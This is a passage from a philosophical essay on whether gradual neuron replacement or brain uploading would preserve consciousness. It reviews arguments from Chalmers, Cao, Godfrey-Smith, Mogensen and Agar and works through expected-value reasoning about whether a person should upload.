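Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt an earlier step in the argument, that the chips could keep Ruth's organisation the same. Godfrey-Smith credits the objection to Cao, who sat in on a course he taught at Harvard around 2006 and kept disagreeing when he said that biological details were irrelevant to the mind.

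Godfrey-Smith argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense. A neuron's function includes its timing, and a chip might respond a millisecond later. Even if a millisecond hardly matters, it is still a difference in function. Two systems can therefore be more or less alike in function, but not simply "the same". The small differences build up as the surgeon replaces more neurons, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to think that Ruth's experience would be unaffected.

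Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, adds that neurons do far more than convert input signals into output signals. She argues that evolution has entangled the brain's information processing with its metabolism. For example, the molecule ATP supplies cells with energy, but brain cells also use it to signal to one another. Support cells called astrocytes influence nearby neurons, and researchers have found that astrocytes in fruit flies directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. A replacement neuron that did all of this would need so many of a neuron's physical properties that very few materials might be suitable for making it.

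The nitric oxide that Godfrey-Smith mentions is a good example. Most of the chemicals that neurons use to signal can't cross the fatty membrane around a cell. The sending cell packs them into small capsules and releases them at a junction called a synapse, where receptors on the receiving cell's surface detect them. Nitric oxide is a gas whose small, uncharged molecules pass through membranes, so a neuron can't store it in capsules or direct it to a particular neighbour. The gas spreads to nearby cells, including those that have no synapse with the neuron.

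Ruth's first chip would therefore have to detect the gas arriving from every side and release the right amount of its own. Once the surrounding neurons were chips as well, they could send one another numbers representing the gas, but someone would have to work out which chips the gas would have reached and how soon.

A neuron's energy supply may also affect when it fires. *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* (Chintaluri and Vogels, 2023), which Seth cites, proposes how firing might protect the cell. An idle neuron uses little ATP, so the machinery that makes ATP stalls. Electrons then leak out and form reactive oxygen species, which are toxic in large amounts. Firing uses up ATP, which restarts the machinery and slows the leak.

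Chintaluri and Vogels tested the idea with a series of computer models. In the first, a spike lowered the level of harmful chemicals in an idle cell but raised it in a cell that was already working hard. Another reproduced the finding that neurons that help fruit flies fall asleep fire faster after the flies have gone without sleep and these chemicals have built up. They also simulated a network of 10,000 neurons, which kept producing bursts of activity after they switched off all its input. The results show only that the hypothesis could work. Researchers have seen these chemicals build up in other kinds of idle cell but not in idle neurons. Chintaluri and Vogels propose a direct test but did not run it. They suggest silencing neurons that normally fire by themselves to see whether the chemicals build up and the cells die sooner.

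If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, a chip that only responded to incoming signals would leave out some of Ruth's spikes. But a chip could also run the equations they used to calculate when a neuron would fire to protect itself.

### How exact a duplicate has to be

Defenders of uploading can therefore reply by adding detail. Chalmers says that if support cells matter, the surgeon should replace them too, and the same goes for anything smaller than a neuron. He adds that his principle holds even if some part of the brain does something silicon can't, because it covers only systems that share our organisation. Cao agrees that her view is compatible with the principle. But someone who wants to live on as software needs a silicon duplicate to be possible, and the principle guarantees only that such a duplicate would be conscious if it existed.

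Simulating a brain might be possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Cao notes that it takes a great deal of computing to simulate two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond. If the simulation has to include every protein in the brain, it may need more time and space than the laws of nature allow.

Another reply is that the duplicate needn't be exact. Neurons are noisy, so a neuron that repeats an operation will give results that vary within a certain band. When Godfrey-Smith presented his objection in 2023, Chalmers answered that an artificial part only has to give results within that band, since the neuron itself can't reliably do any better. Godfrey-Smith responded that this works for a single operation but not over time, because a neuron changes a little whenever it is active and small differences between it and the chip will compound.

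Small timing differences probably would compound, but small disturbances change the course of an ordinary brain's activity too, without threatening consciousness. People stay conscious through changes much larger than a few milliseconds. Alcohol alters the timing of neurons all over the brain, and someone can lose millions of neurons to a small stroke and stay awake. These examples show that a difference in function needn't remove consciousness, though they leave open whether Ruth could stay conscious after losing every neuron, because most of the drinker's brain and the stroke patient's brain is still working biological tissue. Godfrey-Smith agrees that his objection doesn't establish that the biological details matter.

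His objection also leaves much of the original puzzle unsolved. If the differences in function are large, Ruth will probably notice that something is wrong and say so, and the surgeon can stop. If they are only a few milliseconds, she will go on complaining about her headache almost exactly as before. If the headache fades anyway, she will be nearly as wrong about it as she would be with perfect chips. So Godfrey-Smith needs a difference that barely affects what Ruth says but greatly affects what she feels, and his best candidate is the loss of her brain's large-scale rhythms. But then he has to accept, as Block does, that people can be badly mistaken about their own experience.

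### Whether there is always an answer

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, looks for a way to resist the argument without saying Ruth is ever wrong about her experience. Suppose someone gradually replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, without changing its shape. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else, or a fainter bronze.

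Mogensen suggests that Ruth's whole experience of the game might be one large pattern of *brain* activity, involving many areas at once. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. At first she definitely has the throbbing headache. Later it is indeterminate whether she has it, and in the end she definitely doesn't. She never definitely has a mere twinge, so there is no stage at which a conscious person mistakes a twinge for a throb.

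We can make this precise by allowing degrees of truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we could reasonably stop calling something a brain at any point between 30% and 70% silicon, and that all these cut-offs are equally good. When Ruth is 40% silicon, three quarters of the acceptable cut-offs are higher than that, so it is true to degree 0.75 that she has the headache. At 50% silicon the figure is 0.5, and at 60% it is 0.25. These figures measure how true it is that she has a throbbing headache, not how strongly it throbs.

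Some philosophers reject degrees of truth and think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, there is one neuron whose replacement ends Ruth's experience, so step 3 would be false. Mogensen tries to make this less shocking. Imagine writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, until you leave no mark. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes don't get paler. Similarly, the brain state that carries Ruth's experience could degrade bit by bit while the colours she experiences stay bright, until the state can no longer carry any experience.

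The reply needs a further assumption. Suppose the surgeon first replaces every neuron that handles vision. We might expect Ruth to become blind while still hearing the crowd, and to insist that she could see the game, which is the kind of mistake Mogensen wants to avoid. He answers that the activity in her hearing areas is conscious only as part of the overall pattern, which still includes visual information, now partly in silicon. So either the whole pattern counts as brain activity and Ruth both sees and hears, or it doesn't and she does neither. Ordinary blindness from brain damage is different because the overall pattern then contains no visual information.

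This assumption, which philosophers call holism, is controversial. Chalmers accepts a version of it, so he can't easily object. But Block, probably the best-known philosopher who defends a biological view, favours a theory much like Lamme's, on which small areas can produce experience by themselves. So he can't use Mogensen's reply, but he doesn't need it because he is willing to say that Ruth is mistaken.

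Many philosophers, including Chalmers, also find it hard to accept that there could be no fact about whether someone is in pain. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually from single cells to human beings, so it would be surprising if one generation was definitely unconscious and the next definitely conscious. This is reasonable, but borderline cases in evolution would presumably involve faint and simple experiences. Ruth's case would be peculiar because it would be indeterminate whether she has an intense headache or no experience at all, with nothing definite in between. A theory that allows this is coherent, but about as strange as the mistake it was meant to avoid.

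None of the three replies gives a positive reason to think that silicon Ruth would feel nothing. A biological theorist can answer the argument by saying that a rational, attentive person might lose most of her experience without noticing, that there might be no fact about whether she is in agony, or that the chips can't be good enough. Only the last of these seems easy to believe, and it is a prediction about technology and physics. If that prediction is false, the replacement argument gives a moderately good reason to expect Ruth to stay conscious.

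### From replacement to scanning

A digital upload made from a scan never goes through these stages, but Chalmers thinks the conclusion still applies to it. If experience depends only on organisation, it doesn't matter how a system came to have that organisation. An accurate scan of Ruth at the basketball game, running on a computer with the right inputs, would have the same throbbing headache as the Ruth whose neurons the surgeon replaced.

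Chalmers concedes that the dancing argument can't rule out the possibility that experience depends on a system's past, because flipping a switch can't change a circuit's history. But he finds it implausible that the distant past could affect present experience without leaving a trace in the system, and none of the main biological theories depends on that idea.

The difference in hardware is a more serious gap. Ruth's new brain has a separate chip for each neuron, and the chips affect one another directly. An ordinary computer has far fewer processors, which work through a long list of simulated neurons. To get from one to the other, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who follows the neuron's rules. One person then takes over the work of two, keeping written notes on the state of each, then the work of four, until a single worker with an enormous pile of notes does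 everything, like Searle in the Chinese room. Chalmers thinks the whole system is conscious if the notes still affect one another in the right pattern through the worker, though he doesn't think the worker has Ruth's experiences.

One worker would be far too slow to follow a basketball game. Chalmers admits that his dancing qualia argument doesn't apply to systems that run at different speeds, but he replies that it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed the character of experience. A fast enough computer would avoid the problem.

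Some functionalists would object to having one processor simulate several neurons. According to integrated information theory, Ruth might be much more conscious with a separate chip for each neuron than with a few shared processors. Shiller's requirement could imply something similar, since a simulated neuron on a shared processor may not have causal powers of its own. These functionalists then face the same puzzle as the biological theorists. Ruth goes on complaining about her headache as shared processors replace the separate chips, so at some stage she must either lose it all at once or be wrong about how bad it is. They can give Block's answer, but they can't reject the replacement argument here and still use it against him.

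Gradual replacement also makes it easier to get the copy right. The surgeon can compare each chip with the living neuron before removing the neuron, and the rest of the brain can adjust to small faults. A scan has to record everything that matters in one attempt, including the strength of each synapse and perhaps the chemistry around it. Chalmers's principle applies only to a system that shares the original's organisation. If the scan leaves out something that affects how the neurons influence one another, the principle does not guarantee that the upload has the same experiences as Ruth, or that it has any.

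## Deciding whether to upload when the answer is unknown

Someone offered the chance to upload would have to accept or refuse without knowing whether Chalmers or Searle is right. The choice depends partly on how likely the upload would be to be conscious, and two surveys give some idea of what informed people think.

### What the surveys measured

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning any computer systems that can have experiences. Eighteen of the participants did research on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no particular expertise. Asked how likely it is that some brain simulations could, in principle, have experiences, participants gave a median answer of 88%,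 compared with 70% for machine learning systems such as chatbots.

Participants gave most of their reasons in reply to a broader question, about whether digital minds of any kind are possible. Those in favour thought that how a brain works matters, not what it is made of. Some cited the gradual replacement of neurons, and some thought it parochial to suppose that only one kind of material could support experience. Those against doubted computational functionalism, suspected that experience needs a biological substrate, or pointed out that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule digital minds out. Philosophers already disagree about these arguments, so the 88% shows how one group weighs them and isn't further evidence.

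It is also easier to agree that some brain simulation could in principle be conscious than that a particular upload will be. A participant might have imagined a simulation of every molecule, and still expect that the cheaper kind a hospital could afford would not be conscious. At least one participant complained that "possible" might mean either logically possible or possible under our laws of nature. On the first reading, even someone who accepts Saad's biological requirement could answer 100%, because the requirement concerns only our laws of nature. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

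The other survey, the 2020 PhilPapers survey, covered academic philosophers in general. According to PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, it asked whether mind uploading, with the "brain replaced by digital emulation", would be survival or death. About 54% of those who answered chose death and 27% chose survival. This result is not necessarily more pessimistic than the 88%, because the question was about survival, and someone who thinks the upload would be a fully conscious new person should answer "death".

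SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe, 2020 edition* (2021) notes that people who expected to survive uploading also tended to expect to survive a teletransporter, which destroys the traveller's body and builds another from new matter. About 40% of philosophers said the teletransporter would kill them. Hardly any of them can have meant that the new body would feel nothing, since it would have an ordinary living brain. The share who said uploading would kill them was 14 percentage points higher, and doubts about whether software can be conscious might explain the difference. But not everyone answered both questions, and nobody asked for their reasons. A question about theories of consciousness in the same survey is more relevant. Caviola and Saad report that about 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism, which made it the most popular answer but not a majority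 view.

### A thousand other species

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel argue from three premises that consciousness can occur in very different materials. Their argument doesn't rely on a thought experiment about replacing neurons.

1. Over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
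2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

If all three are true, consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

A species is behaviourally sophisticated if its members pursue complex goals, and communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whether or not they feel anything. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand such species would be one per billion galaxies, which is a cautious figure. In one survey of scientists, the median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's life, although some astrobiologists think we may be the only one.

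The second premise relies on chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel count two species as having substantially different substrates if their basic chemical building blocks differ. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids, but chemists have found thousands of other sets that would work about as well by some measures. In clouds of sulphuric acid, like those on Venus, living things might widely use silicon alongside carbon.

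Astronomers assume by default that the Earth isn't in a specially favoured position, and the third premise extends this assumption to consciousness. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume by default that humans aren't specially favoured among sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 2% of those species were conscious, they say, we would be strikingly lucky. They suppose that at least 20% are, or 200 of the thousand. It would be odd if all 200 happened to share our chemistry while every species with a different chemistry felt nothing. They expect conscious and unconscious species to differ in some ability, and they see no reason why a different chemistry should always cause such a difference.

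The appeal to luck is questionable because only conscious beings can wonder whether they are conscious. Anyone who asks will therefore find that they are among the lucky ones, however rare those are. The argument then depends largely on the expectation about ability, and a biological theorist who separates ability from consciousness, as Seth mostly does, will not share that expectation.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't count against Seth or Searle, because neither thinks consciousness requires the biochemistry found on Earth. Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree about whether the argument extends to computer chips. Unlike Schwitzgebel, Pober would assume that chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can.

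Pober and Schwitzgebel also agree with Cao and Godfrey-Smith that a silicon chip probably can't do everything a neuron does, and they concede that *humanlike* consciousness may need something very like human neurons. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a digital upload would have experiences unlike any human's or no experiences at all. Someone who uploads to go on enjoying music and coffee might be replaced by a being that feels something else entirely when it praises the coffee, and nobody could tell from the praise whether the feeling was pleasant.

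### Asking the upload, and testing a chip

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will accept machines as conscious because the machines will be so convincing that they make us laugh and cry, and get angry if we doubt them. Agar (2011) replies in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that Searle would expect the same behaviour. If someone challenges an upload, it will perform the machine equivalent of introspection and report, with apparent sincerity, that it is conscious. It will do this whether or not it feels anything, because the person it copies would have done the same.

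If a woman thought before her husband's scan that the upload had a 50% chance of being conscious, she should still think so after a thousand happy conversations with it. Strange or forgetful behaviour would be evidence that the scan had missed something, but normal behaviour wouldn't be evidence of experience.

In 2019, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a test that relies on introspection. Surgeons replace part of your brain with a chip, and you attend carefully to your experience. If it is as vivid as before, you can infer that this kind of chip supports consciousness, and if some of it has gone, you can infer that the chip doesn't.

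Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the test has an "audience problem". The people who want the test worry that a system might process information in the right way and still feel nothing. But the same worry applies to the patient as she examines her own experience. Ruth, the patient in Chalmers's thought experiment, keeps complaining of her headache because the chips send the same signals her neurons did. Someone who fears that her headache has faded will not be reassured when she says it hasn't, and someone who trusts her report probably had little need of the test.

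Agar describes a similar experiment with arithmetic. Surgeons remove the tissue that does your calculations, store it in case you want it back, and replace it with an implant that uses similar methods. Then they ask you to work out five times five by adding fives. You become aware of 10, then 15, then 20, then 25. If Searle is right, the implant calculates without thinking and sends each result to the part of your mind that is still conscious. It is hard to see how you could distinguish that from doing the sum yourself. Agar compares replacing larger parts of the brain to having Alzheimer's disease and an electronic assistant that supplies the names you have forgotten, except that you would not know the assistant was there.

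Real patients can fail to notice very large losses. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, describes people with hemineglect, who lose the left side of their visual world after a stroke on the right side of the brain and often don't realise it. As with Anton syndrome, though, the damage also affects the patient's ability to notice things, which a good chip would leave intact.

If a patient did report a loss of experience, her chip must be sending different signals from the tissue it replaced, because the same signals would have produced her usual reports. Engineers could adjust the signals until she stopped reporting a loss, but nobody would know whether they had restored her experience or only changed what she said about it.

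The experiment would still be worth doing because it would test whether a chip can do a neuron's job, which Cao and Godfrey-Smith doubt. If a patient with a large implant saw, spoke and remembered normally, that would be evidence against their view. It would be weaker evidence about replacing the whole brain. If Mogensen is right that experience might belong to a pattern of activity across the whole brain, a patient with only chips could have no experiences even if a patient with one chip kept all of hers.

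### Searle's wager

Since nobody can check whether an upload would be conscious, Agar treats uploading as a bet. He calls it Searle's wager, after Pascal's argument that even a doubter should try to believe in God, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. Agar's bet is about death, and he assumes for simplicity that uploading destroys the brain, which gives four possible outcomes.

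| | The upload is you, and conscious | The upload isn't conscious |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, and miss the greater powers of an electronic mind | You live, and avoid death |
| You upload | You live longer, with a much more powerful mind | You are dead, and a machine has taken your place |

Agar wrote in *Humanity's End* that the wager requires only that the probability of Searle being right isn't zero. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, answers that a principle of avoiding everything that might cause death is useless as a guide because it rules out too many actions, such as crossing the road. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes another of Levy's examples, which is more of a problem for Agar because he approves of implants that improve particular parts of the brain, and there is some chance that even these would end a person's consciousness.

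Pascal could ignore how likely his reward was because it was infinite, but no payoff in Agar's table is infinite. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar now accepts that the risk of death has to be high enough to matter, and argues that it is. He appeals to epistemic modesty, the principle that people should take a different conclusion seriously when those who reach it have the same facts and no ulterior motive. In the 2011 paper he imagines someone who is 80% sure that computers can think. That person could defend the view enthusiastically in a seminar, but Agar contends that the remaining 20% is enough to make uploading irrational.

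Agar imagines an all-knowing being that offers him a small sum of money if physicalism is true and death if it is false, to show what taking an opponent seriously involves. He is a physicalist, but he wouldn't take the bet. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this just repeats Searle's wager with a different doctrine. The example also works largely because the prize is small. Few people would bet their lives on anything for a few pounds, but patients accept dangerous operations that might give them decades of life.

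So Agar needs to show that the benefit of uploading is also small. First, he expects medicine to greatly extend our lives before uploading is possible. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that we will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than they live through them. If that comes before uploading, someone who refuses to upload might live for a thousand years anyway. Second, Agar thinks the larger benefits of uploading are worth less to us than they sound. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though the average winnings are the same. In his view, modest improvements to the brain would satisfy most of our desires, and a vast increase in intelligence might even remove some of them, such as a parent's desire to care for her children.

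Agar makes an exception for the dying, an idea he credits to the philosopher Mark Walker. If uploading becomes available before medicine can cure a patient's cancer, she has little to lose by trying it.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth tells a story about such a patient. A man has an aneurysm deep in his brain that will soon burst. His doctor suggests a new operation in which surgeons would cool his body to 10 °C and stop his heart for an hour. His neurons would stop signalling. He has read that the conscious self somehow emerges from their activity, so he concludes that the shutdown can't be reversed and the operation will almost certainly fail. He refuses and dies a week later. Years afterwards, his son learns that the operation works and says his father was "killed by bad philosophy". The operation is real, and surgeons have used it since the late 1950s.

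The story does little to show that uploading works. The surgeons' patients wake up with the same living brains, so their reports of experience are as credible as anyone else's, but nobody could say the same of an upload's reports. Hayworth's essay is mostly about whether the upload would be the same person, and he assumes that a simulated brain would feel something. The story is still a good guide to the decision. The man was nearly certain to die if he did nothing, so even a small chance that his philosophy was mistaken was a reason to accept the operation.

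### Forty years or a thousand

How small a chance is worth taking depends on what the person would give up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a woman has 40 years left to live, and that an upload of her would run for 1,000 years. Suppose also that every conscious year is worth the same, that an unconscious upload is worth nothing to her, and that a conscious one would be her. If *p* is the probability that the upload is conscious, uploading gives her 1000*p* years on average. This is better than 40 when

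*p* > 40/1000 = 0.04

so she should upload if the chance is above 4%. Even someone who largely agrees with Searle might put it higher than that. Block's figure of at most 50% gives her up to 500 years on average, and the survey's 88% gives her 880.

The result is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and some of them affect it much more than others. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

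| Change to the example | Chance of consciousness needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| She has only six months to live | 0.05% |
| One conscious upload in ten has a life as bad as hers is good | 5% |
| There is a 50% chance that a conscious upload would be someone else | 8% |
| Each doubling of her remaining life is worth the same | 53% |
| Medicine would give her 900 years without uploading | 90% |

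The row about doubling makes Agar's point about lotteries precise. Starting from one year, 40 years is about 5.3 doublings and 1,000 years is about 10, so by this measure 1,000 years is worth less than twice as much as 40. Someone who values time this way should refuse if she accepts Block's estimate and upload if she accepts the survey's median. Neither way of valuing a long life is irrational, yet their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. Agar's guess about medicine raises the threshold further, to just above the 88% in the survey. For most people who aren't dying, the choice depends at least as much on what else medicine can offer, and on how much they want a very long life, as on the philosophy of mind.

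The row about bad lives has no counterpart in Agar's table, which treats a conscious upload as a good outcome. A LessWrong discussion of his paper, also called *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, mentions the writer Gwern's worry that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for what would feel to them like ages. In the example, if half of all conscious uploads had lives as bad as the woman's is good, the good and bad would cancel out, and no chance of consciousness would be high enough to justify uploading. An upload with no experience could not suffer this way. Pober and Schwitzgebel's concession also allows for unfamiliar kinds of experience, which are harder to enter in the table because nobody knows what a year of them would be worth.

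Some people will also object to deciding by averages. At a 5% chance of consciousness, uploading has the better average outcome, but there is a 95% chance that the woman loses her 40 years and gets nothing. She makes this bet only once, so later wins can't make up for a loss.

### When everyone uploads

With most dangerous procedures, the losses average out over a large number of people. If a million people have an operation that kills one patient in five, about 200,000 will die. Losses from uploading don't average out in this way, because if one accurate upload feels nothing as a result of running on an ordinary computer, every other accurate upload on that kind of computer also feels nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that digital uploads aren't conscious. If a million people upload, the expected loss is still 200,000 people, but there is an 80% chance that all million stay conscious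 and a 20% chance that none do.

This makes no difference to one person deciding alone, but it can make an enormous difference to a society. If the chance of consciousness is 5% and all eight billion people on Earth follow the 4% rule, they all upload. Each person's choice is defensible by that rule, since it exchanges 40 years for an average of 50, but together their choices create a 95% chance that nobody on Earth feels anything.

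If all that matters is the average number of conscious years, this is still a good choice. Most people would probably disagree, because they also care whether there is anyone in the future. The survivors of a dangerous operation can look after the dead patients' children and stop performing the operation. But if uploading removed consciousness, the hospital would record a million successes. If doubts fade as Chalmers predicts, each apparent success would make the next person more willing to upload.

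In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a society like this, with extraordinary wealth and technology and many intelligent systems, but no conscious beings to enjoy any of it. He compares it to Disneyland without children. In his version, competition leads minds that start out conscious to hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient parts that aren't. If the biological theorists are right, a society could end up the same way without any such competition, because its members uploaded themselves to live longer.

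The risk is shared only among uploads of the same kind. On Block's view and on integrated information theory, the same software might be conscious on one machine and not on another. A society with several kinds of hardware and many people who kept their brains would therefore be much less likely to lose all its conscious members. Such a mixture might be hard to maintain. Agar doubts that people with ordinary brains could live securely alongside uploads whose powers kept increasing, and those people would be no safer if the uploads felt nothing.

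### Waiting, partial steps and living copies

The 4% rule compares uploading today with never uploading. The woman could instead live out most of her 40 years and upload at the end. If she is sure to get the chance, this gives her 40 + 1000*p* years on average, which is more than she gets by uploading now, however likely uploads are to be conscious. But an accident or a disease might destroy her memories before she uploads. If the probability of that is *q*, she loses 1000*pq* years on average by waiting, ignoring any ordinary years she also loses. With *p* at 50%, she should wait as long as *q* is below 8%.

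Hayworth's main proposal is for doctors to fix a patient's brain with chemicals and embed it in plastic, so that it could be stored for a century until somebody can scan it. It is uncertain whether this would preserve what matters. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that 312 neuroscientists largely agreed that memories have a physical basis that doesn't depend on continuing activity, but not on what that basis is. A patient at the end of her life would lose little besides money, though, and the procedure would leave the choice between a digital upload and something else to people in the future who may know more.

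People in the future may not know more about consciousness than we do. Agar points out that philosophers still take ancient Greek ideas about the mind seriously, while ancient Greek physics is only of historical interest. If Block's harder problem has no solution, a society could wait for centuries and be no better informed. Anyone who died in the meantime would lose the chance to upload. Caviola and Saad asked participants about a related policy, a ban on creating any digital minds until 2040, and found mixed views that leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare. Opponents feared that, after a ban, the first digital minds would arrive when more was at stake.

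A more cautious person might replace only part of her brain. Agar would accept implants for peripheral jobs such as processing visual information, but would stop well before the parts most closely involved in conscious thought. In Orbiter's *Consciousness in the Cloud?*, the researcher Steven Michael Crane says someone could "perhaps" keep the brainstem, thalamus and insula, which he regards as crucial to consciousness, and replace the rest with artificial parts. On a theory like Lamme's, which ties visual experience to activity at the back of the brain, even the visual implant Agar would accept might leave a person blind without her knowing it.

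Surgeons could keep the removed tissue alive and put it back later. This would limit how long any loss lasted, but it wouldn't help anyone discover the loss. The chips would send the usual signals to the parts of the brain that store memories, so after getting her own neurons back, the patient would remember the whole period as normal. She would also have no reason to ask for her neurons back while the chips were in place.

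Scanning a brain without destroying it is safer still, because the original person goes on living even if the copy isn't conscious. It doesn't help much if she wants to avoid death, since she will still die and leave behind a copy that may or may not be conscious. But it would let a society benefit from uploads' work and company without anyone risking their life on a theory of consciousness.

A living copy is much more likely than a digital upload to be conscious on all of the biological accounts, and functionalists have no reason to doubt its consciousness either. But it would age. If a living copy had a 95% chance of being conscious and lasted 80 years, it would give the woman 76 years on average, far fewer than the 500 she might get from a digital upload with an even chance of being conscious. She could have another copy made every 80 years, but each time she would face the question of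 whether the copy was still her. For a society, the shorter lives might be worth accepting, because a city of living copies, or of people who had never uploaded, would still have conscious inhabitants even if every digital upload felt nothing.
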